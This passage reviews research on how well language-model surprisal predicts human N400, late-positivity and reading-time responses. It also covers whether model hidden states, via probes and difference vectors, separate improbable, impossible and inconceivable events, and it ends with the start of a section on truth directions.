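Implausible endings produced the largest N400, followed by unrelated ones. GPT-3 surprisal predicted the N400 better than any other single measure. Adding surprisal to the regression improved the fit by a χ² of 126.6, compared with 114.5 for people's plausibility ratings and 31.6 for the share of people who supplied the word. Two measures of how similar a word was to its context improved the fit by 30.6 and 49.1. These values rank the measures but do not show what share of the N400 each one explains.

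Once the regression included surprisal, plausibility ratings added almost nothing (χ² = 1.9, p = 0.72). Michaelov and colleagues conclude that predictability alone may explain why implausible words produce a larger N400. The main mismatch was that related words, such as "incorrect", produced nearly as small an N400 as the expected words, but GPT-3's surprisal predicted a larger one.

GPT-3's surprisal also correlated at 0.85 with rated implausibility. But the sentences fell into two groups, rated either below 2 or above 3.5, and a measure can correlate highly with such ratings just by distinguishing the groups. The implausible endings mix nonsense, such as getting "some much needed airlines", with odd but possible statements, such as the one about being screened. The study therefore shows that surprisal and the N400 both respond to implausibility, but it does not test whether either separates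 the impossible from the unlikely.

### The axe, the menu and the tourist

In ordinary text, likely next words are usually also related to the topic, so a measure of either likelihood or relatedness will predict the N400. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, used three German experiments that had separated the two. They calculated surprisal with a 13-billion-parameter model and two versions of GPT-2, with 876 million and 176 million parameters.

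| What readers saw | People's N400 | People's late positivity | Model surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sharpens or eats an axe, with a mention of stacking wood or watching a film in between | larger for eating, and larger after the film | larger for eating only | higher for eating, and higher after the film |
| John enters or leaves a restaurant, then opens the menu | no difference | larger after leaving | higher after leaving in the largest model, almost no difference in the smallest |
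| Someone dismisses, weighs or signs a tourist, after a story that repeats the word "tourist" | no difference | grows from dismissing to weighing to signing | higher for weighing and signing than for dismissing, with little difference between them |

Eating an axe breaks a selectional restriction, while opening a menu after leaving a restaurant is physically possible and conflicts only with what people know about restaurants.

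In the usual regression, surprisal significantly improved the fit for both brain responses in every experiment, except for the N400 in the tourist experiment when surprisal came from the smallest model (χ² = 0.17, p = 0.68). Krieger and colleagues then fitted a separate regression on surprisal alone for each reader, electrode and moment in time, and averaged the predictions for each type of sentence. But the predicted differences between sentence types were generally smaller than the recorded ones, and some did not match the recordings at all.

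The tourist sentences come closest to comparing the unlikely with the impossible. Weighing a tourist is odd but possible, while signing one breaks a selectional restriction. The late positivity was larger for signing, but average surprisal barely differed, and in the largest model it was higher for weighing. One likely reason is that the story led people to expect a different noun after "weighed". A model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1, so a high probability for another noun leaves less for "tourist", whether or not the event is possible.

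The late positivity may reflect how implausible an event is rather than whether it is possible. People rated signing a tourist as less plausible than weighing one. When Quante and colleagues held plausibility nearly constant, the difference in the late positivity disappeared.

Krieger and colleagues argue that researchers have been comparing surprisal with the wrong brain response. In theory, surprisal depends only on how likely a word is to come next, so a loose association with the topic should not lower it. In these experiments, such associations affected the N400 but not the late positivity. They propose the late positivity as the better measure of true surprisal and attribute its poor match with model surprisal to the models, whose probabilities are still too sensitive to association.

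Part of this argument depends on a statistical correction. In a third version of the menu experiment, John enters an apartment and opens the menu. A large N400 masked the late positivity at the electrodes where researchers expected it. The positivity appeared after they estimated the effect of association and held it constant. Even then, none of the three models adequately reproduced the late positivity for the two implausible versions.

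*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) breaks surprisal into parts and uses them in a single information-theoretic model of both brain responses, the N400 and the P600.

### Delays that surprisal does not explain

Surprisal can correctly predict the direction of an effect but badly misestimate its size. The clearest examples are garden-path sentences, which initially lead readers to a mistaken interpretation. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", someone fed the lamb to the girl, but most readers first assume that the girl fed a lamb. The sentence is grammatical and describes a possible event, so it tests how well surprisal predicts the difficulty of recovering from a misreading.

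Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, start from a reading experiment by Huang and colleagues. When a sentence began "The girl fed the lamb" instead of "The girl who was fed the lamb", readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on the main verb "was" and the next two words. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. Reading times rise by roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, so surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

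Perhaps people keep fewer interpretations in mind than a language model does. Timkey and colleagues tested this with a model that builds explicit sentence structures, limiting it to between 1 and 1,000 at a time. Stricter limits increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small to match that of human readers, even when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the correct interpretation. They suggest that readers also reanalyze the sentence. Researchers often interpret the late positivity as a sign of similar repair, so surprisal may miss much of what people do after they notice something is wrong.

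### Stories that make nonsense sensible

Surprisal adapts to fiction, though not always as fully as human responses do. In the peanut story, listeners had a smaller N400 when the peanut was described as "in love" than when it was described as "salted". *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (2023), by Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, repeated this test with six Dutch language models. The story weakened the usual preference for "salted" in all six, but only two, both versions of GPT-2, reversed it as people did.

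Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested ten English models on translations of the same stories. In one, a nurse consoles either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. The oar's surprisal was much higher at its first mention, but by the third mention it had fallen nearly to the sailor's. The gap in people's N400s had disappeared by then, but most of the models, all except the largest, still showed a statistically significant gap (p < 0.01).

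Repetition could explain some of this fall, because language models tend to repeat earlier words. Hanna and colleagues therefore also used stories ending with an adjective that hadn't appeared before. After a story about a diamond who talks and likes to eat erasers, "foolish" had much lower surprisal than "valuable". Without the story, "valuable" had the lower surprisal. An animacy violation can therefore have low surprisal if it fits the preceding text.

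People sometimes find an unusual event easier to read about than an ordinary one. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested nine models for this reversal, using materials from earlier reading experiments, including Jiang and Filik's dream stories. In another set, the text describes Mary as either boring or surprising, and she then digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. All the odd endings are possible, so the study covers only unlikely events.

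The models passed two basic plausibility checks. Without special context, they gave "shovel" a higher probability than "fork", and describing Mary as surprising raised the probability of "fork". The odd endings became more predictable by 1.98 standardised units after a description of a surprising person and by 1.06 when the sentence was set in a dream.

But the odd ending never became more probable than the ordinary one. A positive score would mean the order had reversed, as it does for people. The average score across all contexts was −4.59 (95% interval: −5.41 to −3.80). In the dream stories, every model scored between −8.6 and −12.1.

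An invented example shows why the reversal is so difficult for a model that predicts one word at a time.

| | Shovel | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Mary is boring | 80% (0.3 bits) | 0.1% (10 bits) |
| Mary is surprising | 30% (1.7 bits) | 1% (6.6 bits) |

The surprising context makes "fork" ten times as probable, but the model also has to divide probability among "spoon", "hat" and every other odd tool, so "shovel" remains the most likely word. A reader may instead expect something odd without expecting any particular object, in which case any odd object meets that expectation.

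People usually show the reversal at the end of the sentence rather than at the odd word, so the comparison with models is not exact. Liu and colleagues also checked the later words and found no consistent reversal there. When they asked reasoning models to think first and then rate how expected each ending was, the reversal appeared in three of the four kinds of context. This suggests that a model can use the context to judge an odd event even when its next-word probabilities don't reflect that judgement.

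In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) tested how many supposedly nonsensical sentences could make sense in the right context. They took 200 sentences from five collections, including animacy violations and claims about impossible sizes, and asked two small chatbots to write a few sentences of context that would make each one sensible. With these contexts, people's average ratings rose from about 3.9 to between 5.3 and 5.4 on a scale from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense").

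Two people rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" 1 on its own and 6 with a description of lightning that made the objects in a portrait appear to run. For other sentences, such as "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall", neither chatbot's context helped. The improvement in ratings may be somewhat inflated, because each person rated a sentence alone and then immediately rated it again with a context written to help. Agreement between raters was also low (a rank correlation of 0.16).

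Olsen and Padó's study shows that a sentence from a collection of "impossible" sentences may only lack a suitable context. A test of surprisal on such sentences could be measuring how easily a model supplies that context. The study did not measure surprisal, so it does not show whether a context that makes a sentence less strange would also lower its surprisal.

### Does surprisal theory say anything without a particular model?

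Different language models assign different probabilities, so surprisal theory needs to specify which model's probabilities matter. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) argues that without this choice the theory makes no testable predictions, because some language model will fit any given pattern of difficulty.

The proof constructs such a model. Let d(w | c) be the difficulty of word w in context c. Using base 2 to match bits, define

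q(w | c) = 2^(−d(w | c)) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is the sum of 2^(−d) over all the words that could come next, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log₂ q(w | c) = d(w | c) + log₂ Z(c)

The last term is the same for every word in a given context, so within that context surprisal under q differs from difficulty only by a constant.

In Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke's experiment, readers found unlikely words harder than impossible ones. Suppose the same is true in a context that only three words can follow. The difficulty scores below are invented.

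| Word | Difficulty | Probability under q | Surprisal under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 57% | 0.81 bits |
| Impossible | 2 | 29% | 1.81 bits |
| Unlikely | 3 | 14% | 2.81 bits |

Surprisal under q is always 0.19 bits below difficulty, so the theory fits perfectly. This fit requires q to make the impossible word twice as probable as the unlikely one. If readers had found the impossible word harder, a different q would have fitted just as well.

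Supporters of surprisal theory can reply that they never meant any language model would do. Cotterell agrees, but objects that many recent papers use whichever type of model is popular without explaining why it should resemble a reader. Hale originally avoided this problem by requiring a probabilistic grammar, on the grounds that people use grammatical rules to understand sentences. Supporters can also reply that the theory describes the problem a reader solves, not the mental steps involved. Cotterell answers that it must still specify which probabilities the reader is assumed to have, and justify them with evidence other than the reading times it is trying to explain.

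For two decades, most researchers assumed that the right probabilities for predicting human reading were those of the text itself. If so, models that predict text more accurately should also predict reading times more accurately. This held at first, but Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that the fit to reading times gets worse once models become good enough, and later studies confirmed this across several families of models.

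Some researchers defend larger models on the grounds that their middle layers still predict reading times well. Cotterell replies that the original prediction was about how closely a model's output matches real text, so this finding does not support it. But Cotterell allows that researchers may have been using the wrong text, and that models trained on conversation might keep improving.

Cotterell's argument does not undermine every successful test. GPT-3's developers trained it without any N400 data, so it could have failed to predict the recordings in *Strong Prediction*. The problem arises when researchers try many models and keep the one that fits best.

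Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, add that language models are not interchangeable, even when they fit human data about equally well. They compared three small models' predictions with the words people chose to complete 3,085 sentences. The best correlation with people's choices was 0.45, and the models' probabilities developed quite differently across their layers. Agreement was weakest for words that few people chose, though they note that sparse human data may partly explain this. Because people rarely choose either unlikely or impossible words, good average agreement is little evidence that models match people on them.

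### Why simple word counts predict reading times best

Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer an explanation for why better models fit reading times worse in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. The simplest version uses only the word's own frequency, and the next also uses the word before it. These two versions generally correlated best with reading times in eye-tracking data from people reading 55 ordinary passages, and models using longer sequences did progressively worse.

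They also tested Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. The models' surprisal fitted reading times best around step 1,000 of 143,000, at about the time their probabilities most resembled those of short n-grams. The fit declined as the models learned to use more of the context.

The explanation rests on timing. Readers usually spend under 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need more than 100 milliseconds to prepare each movement. Michaelov and Levy estimate that readers decide to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous one. At that point the brain is still producing the N400 to the previous word, so that word's full meaning can hardly have shaped the decision. Simple expectations based on neighbouring words are available sooner. This argument partly meets Cotterell's demand because it gives a reason to prefer one kind of model,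 independent of how well the model fits.

It applies mainly to ordinary, coherent text and to how long readers first look at a word. Michaelov and Levy accept that wider context also affects reading. An n-gram model could hardly explain why a story about a singing peanut makes "in love" easier to read than "salted".

### When a better match makes a worse detector

Even if surprisal matched the N400 perfectly, it might be poor at telling impossible claims from unlikely ones. In Quante's experiment, the N400 was no larger for the impossible bird than for the possible but absurd pig, and eggs that eat toast barely increased it.

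In the menu experiment, people showed no N400 effect. The smallest model matched this best because its surprisal hardly depended on whether John was entering or leaving the restaurant. The largest model's surprisal did depend on this, as people's plausibility judgements did, so it wrongly predicted an N400 effect. Pythia shows a similar conflict between judging plausibility and fitting reading times. At training step 1,000, when the 6.9-billion-parameter version was close to its best fit to reading times, it was only slightly better than chance at preferring the doctor to the medication as the discoverer of a cure. By the end of training, it rarely got this wrong but fitted reading times less well.

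But surprisal's errors don't always match the N400's. With the guest and the medication, surprisal was wrong even though people's average N400 differed in the right direction.

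## Do hidden states separate the categories better than output probabilities?

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, hidden states separate the categories at least as well as sentence probabilities do, and much better when relatedness makes the probabilities misleading. Lepori and colleagues provide most of the evidence, and most of their test sentences contain animacy violations. Only one collection of new sentences tests whether hidden states also separate improbable events from events that break a law of nature.

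Hidden states have an advantage because they can be read after the model has processed the whole sentence. In "The cure for the disease was discovered by the medication", the model computes the probability of "medication" from only the words before it. The hidden state at the full stop is computed from the whole sentence, including "medication", so it can reflect whether a medication could have discovered anything. Little of this later processing affects the sentence's surprisal, because only the full stop comes after "medication".

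### A probe at every layer

Kauf and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of their five models to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. Each probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies every number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is plausible. For the left-to-right models, they used the hidden state of a marker after the last word. For BERT and RoBERTa, they used the hidden state of a marker before the first word, which in those models can contain information from the whole sentence.

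They trained each probe on nine tenths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every sentence had been tested. They kept the two versions in each pair together, so no probe was trained on one version and tested on the other. The probes classified one sentence at a time, which is harder than choosing the better sentence in a pair.

For comparison, Kauf and colleagues also trained probes on only people's average plausibility ratings. The table shows the accuracy of these probes beside the range of probe accuracies across the five models, with each model's accuracy averaged over the last third of its layers.

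| Trained on | Tested on | Human ratings | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher and laptop | teacher and laptop | 98% | no significant shortfall |
| nanny and boy | nanny and boy | 84% | 72–79% |
| nanny and boy | teacher and laptop | 98% | 67–83% |
| teacher and laptop | nanny and boy | 73% | 56–65% |
| active sentences | passive sentences | 91% | 53–79% |
| passive sentences | active sentences | 92% | 60–79% |

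Impossible events are easier to detect than unlikely ones from the hidden states, as they are from the output probabilities. Animacy violations are easy to detect from the later layers, and in most models from the middle layers too. For unlikely events, only some middle layers of MPT matched the human ratings.

A probe trained to distinguish impossible events (a laptop buying a teacher) from plausible ones (a teacher buying a laptop) did poorly on unlikely events (a boy tutoring a nanny). Kauf and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent selectional restrictions distinctly. But human ratings also reached only 73% on this test, and they don't encode animacy separately. The gap between impossible and plausible events is wide, so the probe's cut-off can lie almost anywhere in it, and many unlikely events will end up on the plausible side. A badly placed cut-off probably explains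 some of the failure.

Transfer in the other direction is also evidence against a fully separate representation. Probes trained on the nanny sentences averaged 75% on the laptop sentences, the same as on the nanny sentences. If the models represented animacy violations entirely separately from unlikely events, those probes should have failed on the laptop sentences.

The last two rows of the table show how easily a probe can learn a shortcut. In the early layers, probes trained on active sentences scored between 35% and 44% on passive ones, worse than guessing. They had probably learned something about the order of the nouns. The person comes first in "The teacher bought the laptop" but last in the equally plausible "The laptop was bought by the teacher". Training on both kinds of sentence removed most of the problem, so the later layers contain information about plausibility that holds for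 both orders.

Kauf and colleagues also trained a probe to sort sentences into impossible, unlikely and plausible, with broadly similar results. However, they defined the three classes by people's ratings. A sentence with an average rating of 1 or 2 out of 7 counted as impossible, so a possible event that everyone found absurd would have received the same label as an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

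### Subtracting one hidden state from another

Lepori and colleagues used a simpler method with fewer opportunities for shortcuts. They took pairs of sentences that describe the same action with endings from two different categories, such as chilling a drink using snow and using fire. For each sentence x, let h(x) be the hidden state of the final full stop at a chosen layer. If aᵢ is the improbable sentence in pair i and bᵢ is the impossible one, the difference between them is

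dᵢ = h(aᵢ) − h(bᵢ)

Averaging over all n pairs gives the modal difference vector:

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

To classify a new pair, they multiply each number in a sentence's hidden state by the matching number in v and add up the products. This total, called the projection, measures how far the hidden state lies in the direction of v. The method is correct if the improbable sentence has the larger projection:

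h(a) · v > h(b) · v

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. In this invented example they contain two.

| Action | Improbable | Impossible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling a drink | snow (4, 1) | fire (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Baking a cake | airfryer (3, 5) | freezer (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Average | | | (1.5, 1) |

Suppose the sentence about smashing a pumpkin with a boulder has the hidden state (2, 3), and the sentence about smashing it with a leaf has (1, 4). The boulder sentence's projection is 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 6, and the leaf sentence's is 1 × 1.5 + 4 × 1 = 5.5. The method correctly picks the boulder sentence because its projection is larger.

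Subtraction removes what the two sentences in a pair have in common, such as the cake. Averaging weakens differences specific to one pair and keeps those that recur across pairs. Unlike logistic regression, the method has no weights to tune, but it cannot separate the intended difference from any other consistent difference between the two sets of sentences. If the impossible endings tended to be longer words, the vector would partly measure word length.

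Lepori and colleagues built a separate vector for each of the six pairs of categories, using the sentences that Hu and colleagues wrote for *Shades of Zero*. To choose the layer, they built each vector at every layer from four fifths of the sentence pairs and tested it on the rest. They took the layer with the best score, or the middle one if several tied, and rebuilt the vector there from all the sentence pairs.

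They compared the vectors with three alternatives. The first was the summed log-probability of the sentence. The second used principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. They calculated the first three components from ordinary Wikipedia sentences and kept whichever best separated Hu's pairs. The third used random directions, selected in the same way.

### Results on new sentences

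The study covers eleven models from four families (GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2), with up to 13 billion parameters. Five of them have at least 2 billion. The test sentences came from three collections that were not used to build the vectors: one written by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, one compiled by Kauf and colleagues, and one from Goulding and colleagues' 2024 study of how children and adults judge what is possible.

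| Collection | Example of a violation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Goulding and colleagues | someone is born with two wings | impossible |
| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues | a microscope funds research | inconceivable |
| Kauf and colleagues | a laptop buys a teacher | inconceivable |

In the five larger models, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison possible with these collections, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the principal components and the random directions. Lepori and colleagues show the accuracies in bar charts but do not give the numbers in the text. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), an announcement of the study, puts the accuracy at roughly 85% even for close categories such as improbable and impossible, but does not specify which sentences that figure covers.

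Lepori and colleagues count animacy violations as inconceivable, so two of the three collections contain no impossible sentences (see the last column). Every result for improbable against impossible on new sentences therefore depends on Goulding's collection, and there are no results on new sentences for impossible against inconceivable.

Goulding's sentences do test generalisation, though. The impossible events in Hu's collection break physical laws, as when someone bakes a cake in a freezer, while Goulding's include biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings. A vector that encoded only heat and hardness should not have helped with the biological cases.

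The vectors have their clearest advantage on pairs that other methods get wrong. In Kauf's collection, the two sentences in each pair contain the same words in a different order, and both the vectors and sentence probability handled them well. In Vega-Mendoza's, the inconceivable sentence stays on topic while the improbable one does not. For example, research is funded by a microscope (inconceivable) or a traveller (improbable). The vectors handled these pairs well too, but sentence probability was systematically wrong, as it was for the guest and the medication. This is good evidence that a model's hidden states can contain the right answer when its probabilities favour the wrong one.

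The principal components also did well on Vega-Mendoza's misleading pairs, possibly because every possible sentence there ends with a living thing and every inconceivable one with a lifeless thing. A direction that measured only whether the last noun named a living thing would score perfectly, even if it didn't encode who can fund research.

The same direction would fail on Kauf's pairs, because "The laptop bought the teacher" ends with the living thing. Principal components did fail on those pairs, but the modal difference vectors succeeded on both collections. That makes the simple explanation less likely for the vectors but doesn't rule it out, because the two results come from different vectors, possibly at different layers. The vector for Kauf's pairs separates probable from inconceivable events, and the one for Vega-Mendoza's separates improbable from inconceivable events.

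### Is the comparison with probability fair?

Some of the vectors' advantage over sentence probability could come from the labelled examples that Lepori and colleagues used to find each vector's direction and choose its layer. For sentence probability, they fixed the rule in advance, always counting a higher score as more possible.

Labels can also improve a score based on probabilities. A researcher could use labelled pairs to learn when to reverse a model's choices, which would have helped with the guest and the medication, or to correct for word frequency, relatedness and length. The summed log-probability in this study includes no such corrections, so it isn't the best score available from a model's output.

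The labels do not fully explain the vectors' advantage, however. Lepori and colleagues also used them to select principal components and random directions, and both did worse overall than the vectors. Simply memorising the test violations could not explain it either, because the labelled sentences were different from the test sentences, and in two of the three collections the violations were also of a different type. Hu's inconceivable endings are abstract nouns like "sigh" in places that call for a physical object, whereas Kauf's and Vega-Mendoza's violations concern animacy.

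Both methods also chose between two sentences, so the results don't give a cut-off for judging a single claim. Kauf's probes did judge single sentences, but they learned from plausibility labels, and even for the three-way probe, "impossible" meant a very low plausibility rating.

### Larger models and finer distinctions

The vectors worked much better on new sentences in models with at least 2 billion parameters than in smaller ones. In the smaller models, sentence probability sometimes did better than the vectors, including at distinguishing probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues infer that these models have no single direction covering both animacy violations and misplaced abstract nouns.

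These results don't establish 2 billion parameters as a threshold, because the smaller and larger models differ in more than size. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and was trained on far less text than the other models. All five larger models date from 2024. Testing the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text, would better isolate the effect of size.

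The gap also concerns how well the distinctions transfer to new collections of sentences. On Hu's own sentences, some distinctions were already clear in smaller models, and they appeared in a consistent order.

1. The models first separated inconceivable events from the rest.
2. They then separated probable events from impossible ones.
3. Probable and improbable events separated next.
4. Improbable and impossible events separated last.

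Lepori and colleagues found this order when they compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, and early checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with later ones. The order agrees with Hu's results for surprisal during training. Models therefore learn to distinguish impossible claims from unlikely ones last, in both their output probabilities and their hidden states.

In Hu's results, the increase in surprisal from improbable to impossible grew with each larger model. Lepori and colleagues say that Hu's study found no substantial change in surprisal with model size, and they contrast this with the development of the vectors. They may therefore overstate the difference between hidden states and probabilities in this respect.

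### How well do the vectors match human judgements?

The researchers labeled the sentences in these collections themselves, and ordinary people often disagree with their labels, especially for Hu's improbable events. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested whether the vectors could predict how people's answers would split on each sentence.

They reduced each sentence to three numbers by projecting it onto three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from those numbers what share of people would choose each category, and tested it on each sentence in turn after fitting it to all the others.

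The table gives examples from Goulding's collection, with predictions from Gemma 2 9B. People had to say whether each event was possible or impossible.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
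| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

In these examples, predictions from the vectors are off by 8 percentage points on average, while predictions from sentence probability are off by 37. Sentence probability barely distinguishes five hours from five years, perhaps because the two sentences differ only in the unit of time and both units are common words. The predictions from the vectors put all three durations in the right order, although they overestimate how possible people think it is to stay awake for five years.

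Lepori and colleagues picked these sentences as illustrations, but the vectors also did better across the full collections. Predictions from the vectors correlated more strongly with people's answers and had smaller errors. The vectors were also better at predicting which sentences people would disagree about. Brown University gives the example of cleaning a floor with a hat, which some people may consider impossible and others just unlikely.

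The vectors also had an advantage in this comparison because they supplied three numbers per sentence, while probability supplied one. The principal components and random directions also supplied three numbers but did worse than the vectors, so the number of inputs alone does not explain the result.

Even a perfect prediction of people's answers would reproduce their mistakes about what is possible. Nearly half of the participants said it was impossible to stay awake for five days, but Randy Gardner, a Californian student, stayed awake for about 11 days in 1963–64.

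### What each vector measures

The three vectors seem to measure different things. Lepori and colleagues projected sentences from several collections onto them and compared the results with people's ratings. One collection has 2,000 varied sentences that people rated for properties such as how easy they are to picture, how much sense they make and how grammatical they are.

Projections onto the probable–improbable vector correlated well with how likely people thought an event was, and less well with the other features measured. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to picture and whether it brings physical objects or places to mind. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use their imagination to distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones.

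The correlations could also come from how the vector was built. Hu's impossible endings are mostly physical objects and the inconceivable ones are abstract, so the vector may only reflect whether a sentence ends with a concrete noun.

The improbable–impossible vector was the hardest to interpret. Its projections correlated with several properties, including likelihood, ease of picturing, whether the sentence makes sense, and grammaticality. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to say what separates possible events from impossible ones in the models. The vector could be measuring how odd a sentence is in general, with impossible sentences being odder than improbable ones.

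When Lepori and colleagues removed any one of the three vectors from the regression, it became significantly worse at predicting how people sorted Hu's events into four categories. Removing a single vector made no significant difference for the other collections, in which people had only two answers to choose from.

### Do models use these directions?

Information can be present in a hidden state without affecting what the model writes. The hidden state of a full stop might differ between the snow and fire sentences just because the words differ, even if the rest of the model doesn't use that difference. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the hidden state and seeing whether the output changes.

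Lepori and colleagues wrote 30 openings such as "Someone fed the child with a" and had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B continue them. While each model generated text, they added a multiple of a modal difference vector to its hidden states. The vector pushed the model from probable towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable events. They tried multiplying the vector by 3 and by 5, and judged that 5 worked better.

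To measure the effect, they computed the surprisal of the new text under the same model without the push. Surprisal generally rose in the expected order, from no push to pushes towards the improbable, the impossible and the inconceivable. Some of the continuations also fit the intended category. Without a push, Gemma's continuations had the child being fed with a spoon or a bottle of milk. With a push towards the impossible, it produced "new song" and "video game", and with a push towards the inconceivable, "smile".

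Other pushes did not reliably produce the intended category. When pushed towards the impossible, Gemma generated continuations about measuring furniture using a laser, a telescope or a camera, though a laser works well for that. When pushed towards the inconceivable, Llama generated continuations about hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club. Several of its other continuations were fragments, such as treating a wound using a "French".

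The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the vectors control possibility. A strong enough push in almost any direction is likely to disrupt a model and make its text less predictable. Lepori and colleagues compared their vectors only with no push at all, so the result doesn't show how much an equally strong random push would have raised surprisal. The order of the categories might also reflect the lengths of the vectors. If probable and inconceivable sentences differ most in their hidden states, the vector between them will be the longest, and multiplying it by 5 will disturb the model most.

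Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Even a clearer result would show only that the directions can influence what a model writes. Researchers could test whether a model normally relies on a direction by removing it from the model's hidden states and checking whether the model stops favoring possible events but keeps its other abilities.

### Separating impossibility from plausibility

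Plausibility is the most important confound. People rated Hu's improbable events as much more likely than the impossible ones, so a vector built from such pairs will reflect the difference in plausibility as well as any difference in possibility.

Researchers studying grammar have dealt with a similar problem. Ungrammatical sentences are usually also improbable and strange, so a vector between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences might measure grammaticality, probability or strangeness. Jane Li and Najoung Kim, in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 models using nearly the same method as Lepori and colleagues. They subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones. With paired sentences, this gives the same vector as averaging the differences between the pairs' hidden states.

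Building the vectors from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, so the vectors were not simply measuring probability.

They checked for plausibility in three ways. First, they tested whether vectors for grammar also worked for other properties, including the categories in Hu's sentences. A vector counted as working if it scored clearly better than one built with shuffled labels. Vectors built for one kind of grammatical error worked for another in 56% of tests on average. Vectors for grammar worked for the other properties, and vice versa, in only 11% of tests, which is a small overlap.

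Next, they tested the vectors on sentences that all broke selectional restrictions, half of them grammatical and half not. Accuracy averaged only 1.1 percentage points lower than on plausible sentences, whereas a vector that measured general strangeness should have classified the whole set as bad.

Finally, they removed the overlap mathematically. If θ is the vector for grammar and φ is the vector for another property, such as plausibility, the part of θ that does not point along φ is

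θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) φ

For example, if θ is (3, 4) and φ is (2, 0), then θ · φ = 6 and φ · φ = 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0). This leaves (0, 4), which has no component along φ. After this correction, the grammar vectors worked about as well as before. To confirm that the method could remove a signal, Li and Kim also subtracted the average of other grammar vectors, which reduced accuracy to chance.

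These results make it likely that models represent grammaticality at least partly separately from plausibility. They do not show the same for impossibility, but similar checks would be easy to run. A researcher could remove the probable–improbable vector from the improbable–impossible one and test whether the remainder still separated Goulding's sentences. Lepori's regression is a partial substitute for this test, because the improbable–impossible vector improved predictions even when the regression included the other two vectors. But that vector may have helped only by measuring very low plausibility more precisely.

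Li and Kim's results also suggest that hidden states are not consistently more accurate than probabilities. On pairs of sentences, their hidden-state vectors ranged from 13 percentage points less accurate than sentence probability to 7 points more accurate, and did relatively better in larger models. When the vectors were used to classify single sentences with a fixed cut-off, they were generally less accurate than pairwise comparisons of probability. Unlike Lepori and colleagues, Li and Kim did not search for the best layer, which may have lowered the vectors' scores. Which measure was more accurate also depended on the kind of grammatical error, so neither can replace the other.

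Removing a vector for plausibility is a limited test of impossibility, because the correction is only as good as the vector. A new set of sentence pairs could avoid this problem by matching each impossible event with a possible one that people find equally implausible, much as Quante and colleagues did for human readers. Plausibility would then largely cancel out in the subtraction.

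## Is a sense of implausibility the same as a sense of falsehood?

The two are not exactly the same. A model's hidden states contain information about whether a statement is true that surprisal doesn't capture. But most of the statements used to show this were either true and plausible or false and implausible, so researchers have separated truth from surprisal much better than from plausibility.

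The two ideas are easy to separate on paper.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is in India | Male platypuses are venomous |
| False | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Honeybees can break the sound barrier |

Plausibility, unlike truth, depends on the reader, since a zoologist would find nothing odd about the platypus. A signal for implausibility would wrongly flag the platypus claim and miss the false claim that the golfer said no to the tour. Everything impossible is false, so a signal for impossibility would correctly ignore the platypus claim and catch the one about the bees. But most false statements could have been true, including the one about the golfer, so this signal would miss it too.

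### How researchers find a truth direction

A truth direction is a direction that separates the hidden states of true statements from those of false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They recorded a hidden state at the end of each statement and calculated the direction θ in the same way as a modal difference vector, but with the labels "true" and "false". A new statement counts as true if its centred hidden state has a positive projection onto θ.

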